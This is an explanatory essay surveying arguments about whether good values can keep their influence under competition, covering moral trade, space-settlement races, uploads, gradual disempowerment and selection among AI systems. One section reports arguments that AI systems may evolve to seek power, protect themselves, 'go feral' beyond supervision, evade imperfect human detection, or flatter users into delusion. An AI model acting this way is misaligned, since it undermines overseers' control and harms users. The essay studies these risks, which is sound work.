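MacAskill and Moorhouse use a rough calculation to reject the idea that you should get as much power as you can if other people won't come to share your values. Suppose you have a billionth of the world's power and manage to increase it a hundredfold. You would gain about a millionth of the value you could create if you had all the power. If people's values do tend to converge, MacAskill and Moorhouse think you could add more than this by spending your life making humanity's survival more likely or the future better. They therefore recommend acting mostly as if values do converge. This makes sense as long as convergence is not too unlikely, but their own arguments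 give quite a lot of reason to doubt it.

### Moral trade and threats

*Convergence and Compromise* is more hopeful about trade. A fairly small minority who aim at the good might be enough for a very good future, if they could buy what they care about from others who care about it less. The paper compares them to a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. This collector can get most of the coins with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because most of their owners would rather have the money. People with ordinary tastes might take the Milky Way for their common-sense utopia and leave the other galaxies to total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible. Both groups would get almost everything they wanted. Sometimes groups can even use the same resources. People who value only bliss and people who value only wisdom could agree to create beings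 who are both blissful and wise.

Trade works worst on the views that make a very good future the narrowest target. If value is proportional to resources, those who hold the correct view will always want more galaxies. They will have to bargain with the owners of the Milky Way and with everyone else who always wants more. The groups that always want more have little to offer each other, because each wants the same galaxies for a different purpose.

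MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people with such unlimited wants as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand is an altruist, and power is evenly spread, altruists would get about 1% of the galaxies these groups are competing for. This is the same share as in Christiano's claim, and it leads to the same problem. Altruists may create most of the value that exists, but nearly 99% of the possible value will be missing.

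Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes another way people might gain from cooperating. Most people care a little about problems like poverty in distant countries, but not enough to give much on their own. Suppose each of a thousand people values a dollar spent on reducing poverty at one cent. None of them will give a dollar alone, but if they all agree to give one, each pays a dollar and gets what they consider ten dollars' worth of good. Agreements like this could make a society of mostly selfish people act quite altruistically, although they require some way to make sure everyone pays.

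Bargaining also makes threats possible. Suppose Bob cares a lot about cruelty to animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he agrees, he has fewer resources for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, many animals suffer, which neither of them wanted for its own sake. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people with the correct moral views may also be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources even if nobody carries out a threat.

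On many moral views, bad things count for more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce. If so, threats that used only a small fraction of the universe's resources could outweigh everything good in it. The authors think that threats could make some futures with bargaining worse than extinction. This is a problem for anyone who hopes that intentions will make the future good. Only agents who can plan and bargain can make threats like Alice's, so a chosen future could contain more suffering than an unchosen one.

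It is hard to know how seriously to take threats. Very little has been published about them, partly because people worry that discussing threats makes them more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they haven't looked into the subject in depth. A good legal system might prevent the worst threats, but they aren't sure that everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

### Harm without malice

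MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) gives a simpler reason for optimism, which is that people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Some people will therefore try to create the best possible future, while hardly anybody will try to create the worst. In *On the prospects of longtermism* (2024), Persson and Savulescu agree about people's motives but don't think these motives make a good future likely.

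Persson and Savulescu's main objection is that causing harm is much easier than doing good. Anyone with a car could kill many people today by driving into a crowd, but hardly anyone could save as many lives today. Living things and ecosystems depend on many parts working together, so damaging one part can ruin the whole. Accidents are therefore more likely to harm than to help. People also favour themselves and those close to them, and often harm others as a side effect. Persson and Savulescu add that the worst suffering is more intense than the greatest pleasure, which MacAskill also accepts. They conclude that a hellish future could come about without anyone wanting it.

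The ease of causing harm is a good reason to worry about wars and accidents. It is a weaker reason to expect misery on an enormous scale, because spreading suffering across the galaxy would take institutions that work well for a very long time, which a collapsed civilisation would not have. But institutions can work well and still cause suffering that nobody wants. Factory farming is efficient and has lasted for decades, and the people who run it are trying to produce cheap meat, not to make chickens suffer. Persson and Savulescu are right that a terrible future doesn't require malice, though factory farming is better evidence for this than the example of the driver and the crowd.

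In *Should we expect the future to be good?*, Neil Crawford (2024) makes a similar objection to Christiano. Crawford argues that the future can go badly in many more ways than it can go well. Even if only people with good values had influence, they might build AI systems that didn't share those values, or give the systems values that the builders themselves would later reject. Crawford also points out that many of the people who care most about the long term are fanatics, and that the Nazis also had a vision of the distant future.

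Persson and Savulescu also doubt that longtermism will become a value that a civilisation locks in. It would first have to become a leading ideal all over the world, and most people care much more about their families and the next few years than about strangers in the distant future. MacAskill writes that even he took a long time to accept longtermism. Persson and Savulescu think that people will have to become morally better first, perhaps with the help of biological enhancement. Their objection matters less if moral trade works, because a minority of longtermists could then have a large effect without converting everyone else.

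### Steady improvement or a distant target

In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a participant called Rafael suggested that if people who aim at a mostly-great future will probably miss it, it may be better to aim at something else. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare reaching such a future to a voyage to a small island. Rafael instead pictures society as a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. The priority would then be to improve the ship so that it reliably moves towards better waters, even if it never reaches the island.

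Moorhouse agreed that the comparison with an island could be confusing. He said that people should not simply do whatever makes a great future most likely. For example, giving all power to one group and hoping it decides well might slightly raise the chance of a great future but do a lot of harm if it failed. He sees making great futures more likely as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and he hopes that it will usually lead to the same choices as aiming for steady improvement. Both approaches seem to count against concentrating power, for instance. He also warned against thinking of a future as empty because it achieves only a tiny fraction of what was possible, since it could still be far better than the world today.

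The two approaches sometimes conflict. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus discusses cases where the nearest improvement lies in the opposite direction from the best outcome. A permanent ban on digital minds could be one of these cases. It would prevent people from mistreating digital minds, which might make the next century better, but it would also rule out any future in which most of the value comes from happy digital minds.

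Rafael's ship also needs somebody to steer it. If competition sets its course, the crew can't choose either the island or better waters. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention this possibility only briefly, as one of several things that could block a mostly-great future, but they accept that it could happen even if nearly everyone shared a moral view.

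## How competition produces outcomes that nobody chose

Selection needs only three conditions, which the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that none of this requires genes or living things, so languages, companies and computer programs can meet the conditions too. They can meet them to varying degrees. A successful firm may open new branches that work in the same way, but if it changes its methods the next year, its success does little to spread the methods that produced it.

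Selection also makes the future somewhat easier to predict. Hanson (2008) notes in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* that biologists can predict how creatures behave because they compete with little coordination beyond the tribe. If our descendants coordinate closely, their behaviour will depend on what they want, which nobody knows. Otherwise, it will depend much more on which kinds of behaviour spread.

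Assadi describes two ways in which competition could bring about an evolutionary future. First, competition could settle into a lasting equilibrium. Farming societies replaced foragers, but the industrial revolution then transformed the farming societies. If technology stops advancing, no such revolution will upset whichever practices are winning at the time, and they could last indefinitely. Second, competition could change what the actors value. Even if somebody later stops the competition, the survivors will choose a future using the values it has left them with.

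Stopping the competition would achieve much more in the first case than in the second. An arms race could end if the countries trusted each other, but the work-loving voters imagined earlier would keep working.

### The race to settle space

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, modelled how selection would act on settlers spreading between the stars, to find out whether they could have passed this way without leaving signs that astronomers would notice. In his model, ships called "seeds" land at stars or other "oases", build colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody can enforce property rights over an empty star, so the first to arrive keeps it. Hanson assumes that colonists differ in what they want, that technology has stopped changing, and that the process has gone on long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

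The number of seeds that a colony gets safely to the next region is

*G* = *R* / (*C* × *A*)

where *R* is the resources the colony has built up by the time it launches, *C* is the cost of a seed, and *A* is the number of seeds it has to launch for one to survive the flight. Waiting longer makes *R* larger, but it also slows the colony's descendants down, because their average speed is the distance of each hop divided by the waiting time plus the flight time.

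At the frontier, *G* has to be 1. If it were lower, the settlers there would die out. If it were higher, some colonies could launch a little earlier, with fewer seeds, and still keep up their numbers. Their descendants would pull ahead and become the new frontier. This continues until, on average, only one of the seeds each colony launches survives, and the frontier is moving as fast as it can without dying out. All the growth at the stars then goes into replacing the seeds lost while travelling between them.

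Settlers with other interests can lose territory to faster expanders even if nobody attacks them or objects to those interests. Suppose that each hop covers ten light years and takes 20 years, and that one seed in a thousand survives. A colony that starts with enough resources for one seed and doubles them every ten years can launch a thousand seeds after about 100 years, so its line of descendant colonies advances ten light years every 120 years. A second colony spends half of its growth on concerts and gardens, so it doubles its resources only every 20 years, and its line takes 220 years per hop. After 10,000 years, the first line has travelled about 830 light years. The second has had time to travel about 450, but the first line reached those stars long before.

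Settlers who fall behind the frontier inherit their ancestors' priorities, so Hanson expects them to hurry to catch up instead of building lasting civilisations. He compares this expansion to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. Few settlers would live behind the frontier, and much of the matter and starlight there would go unused, because large projects such as collecting most of a star's light may take too long to produce benefits.

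These leftovers are a problem for the conclusion that the fastest settlers crowd out everyone else. Hanson admits that slower waves of colonists with different preferences might follow and use what the first wave left. Since volume grows with the cube of distance, a second wave at 79% of the first wave's speed would still reach about half the volume (0.79³ ≈ 0.49). Much of space could then belong to colonists who value other things, such as gardens, provided that the first wave left them enough and didn't fight them for it. We can't tell from Hanson's model whether this would happen, because it leaves out property rights and other coordination among colonies.

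Selection also needs many generations, and Hanson gets them by assuming that settlers travel in fairly short hops. *Space races*, a paper on how fast a civilisation could settle the universe, contrasts this with long-range settlement. Crossing the Milky Way in ten-light-year hops would take about 10,000 generations. A civilisation that sent ships straight to distant stars might need only one or two, which would leave much less time for its settlers' values to change.

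### Digital minds that drop what doesn't pay

Digital minds could get through those generations far more quickly than settlers. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines that people can "upload" themselves, or run their minds as software. An upload could copy itself almost instantly, and the copy would need no childhood, so the population might double within days. At that speed, small differences in growth rate soon matter. Suppose one upload spends everything it earns on making copies and doubles every 10 days, while another spends a little on music and doubles every 11. As long as resources last, the first will have ten times as many copies as the second after a year, and about a hundred times as many after two.

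In the first of Bostrom's two scenarios, engineers learn to separate a mind's abilities into modules and connect modules from different minds. An upload might start by hiring an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to express its thoughts, and finally an executive module to manage its life. Uploads that insist on doing everything themselves may enjoy it, like people who knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and lose ground. Eventually the economy might consist of modules and enormous combinations of them, none conscious, which Bostrom calls an "uninhabited society". He compares these combinations to corporations and states, which are very complex but, people generally assume, feel nothing beyond what their members feel.

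In the second scenario, minds remain conscious but spend all their time on dull, repetitive work, because jokes, love, sport and art no longer help anyone compete. Assadi compares such losses to whales losing their feet.

Bostrom is sceptical that art and humour would survive as ways of showing off. A peacock's tail is a burden that only a healthy peacock can bear, and a digital mind might similarly write poems to prove it had ability to spare. But many animal displays exist to attract mates, and uploads can reproduce without mating. An auditor might also be able to inspect a mind's abilities directly, much as lenders today rely more on bank statements than on Rolex watches. Some displays are also wasteful, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest competed by publicly destroying their own wealth.

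Bostrom gives less support for the assumption that human-like minds would be inefficient. He accepts that abilities might work best in bundles about as complex as a human mind, for example if a maths module had to be tailored to a particular language module. Whether consciousness would disappear also depends on whether a mind could do the same work as efficiently without it, which nobody knows.

He doesn't predict either scenario. He wants to undermine what he calls the "Panglossian view", that evolution has produced such good results so far that we can trust it to keep doing so. One of his objections is that we would see a record of success however rare success was. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, everyone able to wonder about it would live on the other 0.1%.

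Minds that enjoy life might lose the competition without dying out. Their numbers could stay the same while their share of the population and its wealth shrank towards zero. Bostrom thinks this would still be a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported much better lives.

Preventing this by eliminating variation would be hard. Error-correcting codes could make every copy exact, but new kinds of mind would still appear as minds learned, grew and exchanged modules. Banning those changes would make society completely static. Besides, some people alive today would happily give up leisure to make many copies of themselves, so the first generation of uploads would probably already include the kind that outcompetes the others.

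### Why the present may mislead

Most people in rich countries don't live as if competition might wipe them out. They have fewer children than they could support, and they spend a lot of money on things that don't help them compete. Hanson's 2009 essay *This is the Dream Time* argues that this is temporary. Income per person has risen because total income has grown faster than the population, but that can't continue forever. Even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10⁷⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the galaxy, in about 23,000 years, and by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years. People may learn to get more value out of each atom, but surely not enough to sustain that growth.

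Population growth could outlast economic growth. Hanson notes that people in rich nations have fewer children, but that groups such as the Hutterites grow much faster. He expects such groups to eventually outgrow the economy and bring incomes down to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. Poverty would leave people with fewer choices. A family with barely enough to eat can't give a tenth of its income to an opera house, as a rich family can. Hanson thinks our descendants will remember our era as a "dreamtime", when people were rich enough to act on false beliefs and impractical values without suffering much for it.

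The argument's doubtful step is the assumption that large families today will lead to large families later. A high birth rate spreads only if the children also have many children, and some of them will leave the group and live like everyone else. Their leaving could slow the spread a lot, but it may not stop it, because over thousands of years the descendants who stayed would increasingly be those inclined to stay. Fifteen years later, in *Dreamtime Drift*, Hanson wrote that he hadn't thought enough about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

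Settling space wouldn't remove the limits on resources. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a reply to Bostrom's idea of a future in which technology can provide almost anything instantly, that our descendants would have only a finite amount of energy even if they could use 99.99% of it in a region expanding at 99.99% of the speed of light. A population that keeps growing exponentially will fill any such region, because the region's volume grows only with the cube of time.

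For example, take ten billion people whose numbers grow by 1% a year, and let them spread out at the speed of light.

| Years from now | Population | Reachable space (cubic light years) | People per cubic light year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10⁹ | 50,000 |
| 2,000 | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 3 × 10¹⁰ | 130 million |
| 5,000 | 4 × 10³¹ | 5 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹⁹ |
| 10,000 | 2 × 10⁵³ | 4 × 10¹² | 4 × 10⁴⁰ |

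After *t* years, the reachable volume grows at a rate of 3/*t* a year. This rate falls below the population's 1% growth rate after 300 years, and from then on space gets more crowded every year. The region around the Sun has roughly one star for every 250 cubic light years. At that density, each person in the last row would have less than a billionth of a gram of stellar matter. Slower population growth only postpones the problem. At 0.01% a year, crowding would start to increase after 30,000 years.

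The last rows could never happen. *Cooperative Evolutionary Pressure and Diminishing Returns Might Explain the Fermi Paradox* (2024) notes that exponential colonisation is mathematically impossible, since each entity takes up some space. Something must stop the growth. If a shortage of resources stops it, each lineage can grow only by using its resources better or by getting some that would have gone to others.

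Schwitzgebel leaves open whether this competition would be hostile. Evolution often favours cooperation, and he suggests it might even favour good taste or benevolence. So the argument from limits gives a reason to expect scarcity, but we can't use it to predict who will do well when resources are scarce. It also requires at least one lineage that keeps reproducing exponentially. Schwitzgebel guesses that a future without such lineages would be unstable, because a single one would restart the competition.

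Assadi adds that the present may also mislead because technology now changes too fast for selection to keep up. Suppose that 1% of the world's people live under an institution that makes their population grow by 2% a year, while everyone else's grows by 1%. They will need more than 460 years to become the majority, roughly as long as farmers needed in Denmark. But an institution that suited the age of steam had only a few decades to spread before electricity and oil changed what was useful. If technological progress slows, selection will have time to finish.

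This applies mainly to selection that works by replacing one population with another. Practices can spread much faster when people copy them. A company can adopt its rivals' methods within a year, so those methods can take over without the company going bankrupt first. Assadi thinks that choice and imitation currently shape the world more than selection does, but people who imitate whatever succeeds can also produce outcomes that none of them planned.

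### Institutions that stop needing people

Space settlers and uploads are a long way off, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how competition might have a similar effect on institutions that already exist. It starts from the idea that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mostly because they depend on people. Most consumers have money to buy coffee because somebody needs their work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of economic output for over a century. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Citizens tend to have less say where oil money funds the government instead of taxes. Even a harmful ideology needs living followers, which limits how much damage it can do to them.

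AI could end this dependence even if no AI system plots against anyone. A company that lets AI make its investments may beat one that waits for human approval, and a government that automates its army may gain an advantage over one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who give in to such pressures to displace those who resist. Each decision may make sense to the person making it, but together they leave people with little to offer that anyone needs. In the milder version, people are still rich by today's standards, but most economic activity no longer has anything to do with them. In the worse version, AI-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford to live.

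Fixing one institution can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it will depend on those companies for revenue, and its citizens will depend on it for income. The citizens will then find it harder to hold the government to account.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such accounts include feedback that makes things worse but none that holds the process back. Past societies argued about new technologies, organised against them and sometimes changed their course. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before the AI itself does. This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose their influence as smoothly as Kulveit and colleagues describe, but a weaker reason to think they would keep it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to try to protect themselves through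 governments and public opinion, but they think AI companies will use their growing wealth to influence both. A country that successfully restricted AI might also fall behind countries that didn't.

### Selection among AI systems

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made a more directly Darwinian argument in 2023. As Boudry and Friederich summarise it, there will be many different AI systems, some will do better than others, and developers will keep and copy features of the successful ones. Lewontin's conditions for natural selection will therefore hold. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as when creatures are related or return each other's favours. Hendrycks doubts that these circumstances would exist between humans and far more capable AI systems. He therefore expects the surviving systems to seek power and protect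 themselves.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions but think domestic animals are a better comparison. Breeders can select for gentleness and obedience, and so can AI developers. Developers also borrow ideas from their rivals and redesign systems in large leaps, so AI systems don't have the separate lines of descent on which natural selection usually works. But Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

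*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also argues that selection for usefulness makes AI systems submissive rather than domineering. The main risk it describes is that they flatter their users, and it cites cases in which chatbots encouraged people's delusions and contributed to psychosis or suicide. The argument is reassuring about whether AI will dominate people, but less reassuring about the effects of domesticating AI. Presumably no developer wanted a chatbot that encouraged delusions. If companies ended up with flattering chatbots because users preferred them, competition produced an outcome that neither the companies nor most users would have chosen.

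The dispute continued in 2026, when the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on AI systems that adapt, reproduce and compete. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* quotes Steels as saying that AI development will inevitably use the power of evolution. Müller warns that evolving systems would be particularly hard to control, and the article compares them to bacteria that become resistant to antibiotics. Boudry replied in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and later continued the argument with the three researchers. In *What Does AI Want?*, he points out that a moth's deceptive markings help its genes to spread, whereas a chatbot doesn't get copied more for deceiving someone.

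AI companies decide what to build next partly by looking at how people responded to the last model, so a chatbot habit that wins users could spread even though no chatbot gains anything from it. AI systems also play a growing part in designing their successors, according to *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), although humans will at first decide which systems get computing power.

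How much this human control protects against self-directed AI depends on how accurately humans identify it. In a model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), an AI system aligned with human interests loses a fraction *c* of its offspring, while humans remove a fraction π of the offspring of any system they identify as self-directed. If humans never make mistakes, aligned systems spread as long as π is greater than *c*. For example, if *c* is 10% and π is 30%, aligned systems keep 90% of their offspring and self-directed ones keep 70%. But if humans catch only one self-directed system in five, self-directed systems lose an average of only 6% of their offspring. That is less than the 10% that aligned systems lose, so self-directed systems displace the aligned ones, even if humans never punish an aligned system by mistake.

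Selection also needs variety, and the most capable AI systems may vary little. Training one costs so much that only a few companies can do it. Those companies build on their own earlier models, and smaller developers often imitate the leaders. They will therefore try only a tiny fraction of possible minds. The first AI system to far surpass humans will probably be a recognisable descendant of today's chatbots, and its character will depend mainly on how its developers trained it. Other developers might make more ruthless systems, but these would be weaker.

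This is a strong objection to the idea of an open contest among all possible AI systems. It is weaker when variants cost almost nothing to make. Thousands of people can give the same model different instructions, tools and amounts of money, then copy whichever combination earns the most.

Competitors can push each other into outcomes that none of them wants even when they are few and similar. Bostrom notes that powers that expect to lose a competition may give up what they value before anyone has overtaken them. Two companies with almost identical models might both cut back on safety testing because each fears that the other will, and this can happen without either going out of business.

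## Whether agents with good values can keep their influence under competition

The settlers who paid for concerts and the upload who paid for music both fell behind because they spent resources on what they valued while still competing. They could have kept up by expanding as fast as their rivals and saving the music for later. Good values might therefore survive competition if waiting works and doesn't sacrifice too much.

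### Spreading first and celebrating later

In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman applied this idea to space settlement. He imagined two neighbouring civilisations that began expanding at about the same time into an otherwise empty universe. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people who lead rich, happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would spread almost exactly as fast, because they can behave like the Locusts until they reach the most distant galaxies they can, and only then use their resources to create happy lives. If each civilisation got half of the universe and wasted none of it, the outcome could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had everything.

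The Eudaimonians' ships would have to carry instructions for what to do in the end, but these would add almost nothing to the AI, star maps and enormous library of technical knowledge that any such ship already needs. Shulman guesses that the instructions might add a billionth to this data and slow the ship by a trillionth. That would leave the Eudaimonians a hundredth of a light year behind by the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years. The instructions wouldn't have to describe a happy life, because they could simply be to obey orders that arrive later.

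In an infinite universe, even this handicap would eventually let the faster civilisation overtake the slower one. If the two start ten light years apart, each has a ten-light-year lead on its own side, and the slower one loses its lead after travelling roughly ten light years divided by its speed handicap.

| Speed handicap | Distance at which the faster civilisation catches up |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 light years |
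| One billionth | 10 billion light years |
| One trillionth | 10 trillion light years |

Because the universe is expanding, ships can only reach galaxies within some billions of light years. A handicap of a trillionth would therefore make no difference, and Shulman expects random delays to matter far more. But the Eudaimonians would lose nearly everything with a handicap of 1%.

One reader of Shulman's post asked whether the Locusts would win anyway by building more ships, since the Eudaimonians would be using their stars to make people happy. Shulman replied that the Eudaimonians could concentrate on building ships too, and switch to making people happy once extra speed no longer gained them much. Another reader thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. It would for people, but programming self-control into a ship is a different problem from finding a person who has enough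 of it.

The Eudaimonians have to stop competing at some point. If the Locusts are still fighting for territory by then, the plan works only if the Eudaimonians can keep what they have, which depends on how easy it is to defend a star system.

### Selection for patience

Christiano makes a similar argument about everyone who plans ahead. An altruist who wants a universe full of happy people won't stand by while somebody else fills it with copies of himself. She will gather and defend resources, as he does, or make a deal with him. As long as both plan like this, they will behave in much the same way whatever their final goals, so selection won't tend to favour the selfish one.

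But selection can favour patient people over impatient ones. Suppose two investors both earn 5% a year, but one spends 4% of her wealth each year and the other spends 1%. After a century, the second will be about 19 times as rich as the first. Christiano adds that people who care about the distant future may have more children to influence it, or use their political power to shape the government of the next century instead of winning today's arguments. He expects the people with the most influence over the world in a thousand years to be those who care today about what happens then.

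History doesn't look much like this, and Christiano offers two explanations. The first is that animals, including humans, rarely work backwards from a distant goal. A rabbit breeds because it has urges that lead to more rabbits, not because it wants there to be plenty of rabbits in a thousand years. Rabbits without those urges leave few descendants. Organisations are somewhat similar. A company that wants growth for its own sake can expand aggressively, but a charity that wants growth only as a means to something else finds it hard to expand without compromising its values.

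Christiano's other explanation is that people are bad at passing on their values. Children grow up to want different things than their parents did. A foundation that lasts for generations must hire new staff, and its aims gradually drift towards what those staff care about. Selection can act only on traits that people pass on reliably, and people have not reliably passed on their plans for the distant future.

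Advanced AI might help agents keep their values and influence. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) describes how a world government could preserve a constitution indefinitely. It could train an AI to enforce the constitution, store copies of the AI in several places, and reload the original to check that later versions still had the same goals. People could also design their successors to share their values, or alter their own minds so that their views never changed. But these methods would work just as well for a tyrant. One of the paper's examples is Stalin filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

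Brian Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, finds it plausible that altruism could survive in the way Christiano describes, but expects it to remain a minority value. Companies, governments and rich people can be very strategic without being altruistic, and Tomasik doesn't see how thinking about the next million years would help anyone displace them. Rich egoists can invest in advanced AI too, and if they expect to live for billions of years, they have as much reason as altruists to plan for the distant future. Tomasik also suspects that selection would remove a good deal of today's altruism, because much of it comes from emotions that are by-products of evolution rather than from long-term strategy.

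Tomasik's examples suggest that selection for patience would do little for altruists in particular. Patient altruists would gain on impatient people, but so would patient egoists and patient nationalists, so altruists' share of the influence held by patient people would stay roughly the same. Tomasik guesses that egoists and altruists will be about as common among the powerful as they are today, with a few quite altruistic people and many who are mostly self-serving.

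### Altruists and fanatics

Some patient people may also be better at spreading their values than altruists are. Crawford, whose doubts about Christiano's argument came up earlier, explores this with the replicator equation, which game theorists use to describe how groups' shares of a population change:

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (*f* − *F*)

Here *x* is a group's share of the population, *f* is its growth rate, and *F* is the average growth rate of the whole population. Growth can come from conversions as well as births. A group's share rises whenever the group grows faster than average.

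Suppose that there are only two groups, altruists and everyone else, with growth rates *f* and *g*. The average is then *F* = *xf* + (1 − *x*)*g*, and the equation becomes

d*x*/d*t* = *x* × (1 − *x*) × (*f* − *g*)

The altruists' odds are *x*/(1 − *x*), their share divided by everyone else's. The logarithm of these odds changes at a rate of (d*x*/d*t*) / (*x*(1 − *x*)), which is just *f* − *g*. So if the growth rates stay the same,

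log-odds after *t* steps = log-odds at the start + (*f* − *g*) × *t*

In Crawford's first example, altruists start at 1% of the population and have a growth advantage of 0.1 per step. Crawford's paper says that they reach 5% within 7 steps, but by its own equation they need about 16.5. Their log-odds have to rise from ln(1/99), or about −4.60, to ln(1/19), or about −2.94, which is an increase of about 1.65 at 0.1 per step. After 7 steps they would have only 2%, and to reach 5% by then they would need an advantage of about 0.24. The paper's figures for an advantage of 0.5, which are 10% after five steps and 60% after ten, are about right. The mistake makes altruists seem to spread more than twice as fast as they would, but it doesn't affect the paper's main argument.

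If good values slowed a group's growth by only 0.01% a year, a group that began with half of the world's influence would hold only about 1% after 46,000 years. That is short compared with the millions of years longtermists have in mind, so even a very small slowdown matters unless something stops the competition.

Crawford then adds a third group, fanatics, who also care about the distant future but want something terrible. Most people grow at a rate of 1, altruists at 1.5 and fanatics at 1.8. The equation gives these shares:

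| Steps | Altruists | Fanatics | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.2% | 98.8% |
| 5 | 10% | 9% | 81% |
| 8.4 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 12 | 12% | 85% | 3% |
| 20 | 1% | 99% | Under 0.01% |

Over the first eight steps, the altruists grow from 1% of the population to 20%, mostly at the expense of people who don't plan ahead. But the fanatics grow even faster, and as they become more common, they raise the average growth rate. Once the average passes 1.5, the altruists' share falls. Starting with five times as many altruists as fanatics makes little difference in the long run, because the fanatics close that gap in between five and six steps.

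It is unclear whether fanatics would have such an advantage. Crawford notes that they recruit well when people are frightened, because they offer a simple story and a group to belong to, and that they are more willing to seize power by force. Altruists may hold back from drastic action because they know they could be wrong about its effects or about what is good. But they may also understand the world better and be more willing to cooperate.

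Fanatical movements also tend to burn out. In another of Crawford's examples, altruists start at 5% of the population and always grow at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups share the other 95%. At any time, one fanatical group grows at a rate of 2 and the other nine at 0.8. One group is therefore always growing faster than the altruists, but each fanatical group averages only 0.92. If each takes one turn at growing quickly, the altruists will have about 95% of the population after ten steps. Nazism grew very quickly and then collapsed, so these changing rates may be closer to how fanaticism works than a constant rate of 1.8.

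Nobody knows what the growth rates will be, as Crawford admits, so the model can't be used to predict who will win. But it shows that Christiano's argument requires more than selection for patience, because altruists also have to grow at least as fast, on average, as every other patient group.

### Copying a rival's strategy

The fanatics' higher growth rate is an assumption of the model. If they grow faster because they use better methods, the altruists could presumably use them too. Christiano later used the term "strategy-stealing assumption" for the idea that this is always possible.

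He took the name from a proof about games such as noughts and crosses. Suppose the second player had a strategy that always won. The first player could then make any opening move, ignore it and follow the same strategy, since an extra mark on the board never hurts. Both players would be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player can't have such a strategy.

Christiano (2019), in *The strategy-stealing assumption*, suggests that competition for the future may work in a similar way. He assumes that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the distant future, a similarly sized group of humans could use a similar strategy to gain about as much "flexible influence", which they could later use for whatever they valued. More generally, the strategy-stealing assumption is that agents with good values can copy any competitor's strategy and so have no inherent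 disadvantage.

If the assumption holds, bad values can't spread just by winning competitions. Suppose an AI with bad goals controls 1% of the world's resources, and people divide the other 99% equally among 99 groups. Each group can do whatever the AI does, so each should end up with about as much as the AI. The AI can then expect 1% of the future, the same share it started with.

This argument works better for majorities than for minorities, because a majority can copy what a minority does, but a minority can't copy a strategy that depends on having most of the votes or the biggest army. If people with good values start out with 1% of the world's resources, as in Christiano's earlier example, the other 99% may be able to gang up on them. Institutions can also favour some values over others. *The strategy-stealing assumption* gives the example of a parliament whose obscure rules help one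 side in ways the other can't imitate. Christiano treats the assumption as a plausible default, though he doesn't claim to have a clean argument for it, and he lists eleven ways it could fail.

Copying a strategy doesn't require people to do the work themselves. In his 2025 talk on whether goodness can compete, Carlsmith gives the example of parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work according to the parents' values. Carlsmith is confident that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with AI at almost any task. People's values could still compete if the AI systems worked for those people.

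Several of the exceptions in Christiano's post concern people who have AI systems compete on their behalf. It may be easier to build an AI that pursues something simple to measure, such as clicks, than one that pursues what people really want. People also have to stay alive and sane during the competition, and they care about many things besides future influence.

These other concerns could greatly reduce people's influence over the distant future. Suppose that people own 90% of the world's resources and put a tenth of them towards influencing the distant future, while AI systems with other goals own 10% and use all of it that way. The AI systems would then have slightly more influence over the distant future than the people. Christiano describes this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change how the rest of the competition works. The researcher Wei Dai replied in a comment on Christiano's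 post that even a one-time advantage could mean losing much of the universe's potential value. Wei Dai also thinks that an AI that has to respect its users' mistakes will be worse at long-term planning than one that doesn't. Christiano answered that instead of giving narrow orders, users could ask the AI to gain influence on their behalf and keep them in control of it. But he shares the worry that people will hand their resources to an AI with the wrong goals because it seems like a good idea at the time.

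### Races that nobody wants

Competition can cause some losses whether or not good agents keep up. Suppose two civilisations are settling the same region of space, and each burns a third of its stars to try to travel slightly faster than the other. They end up level, as they would have if neither had burned any, but with a third fewer stars each. Even if one wants the stars for making happy people and the other for making paperclips, both would prefer to keep them.

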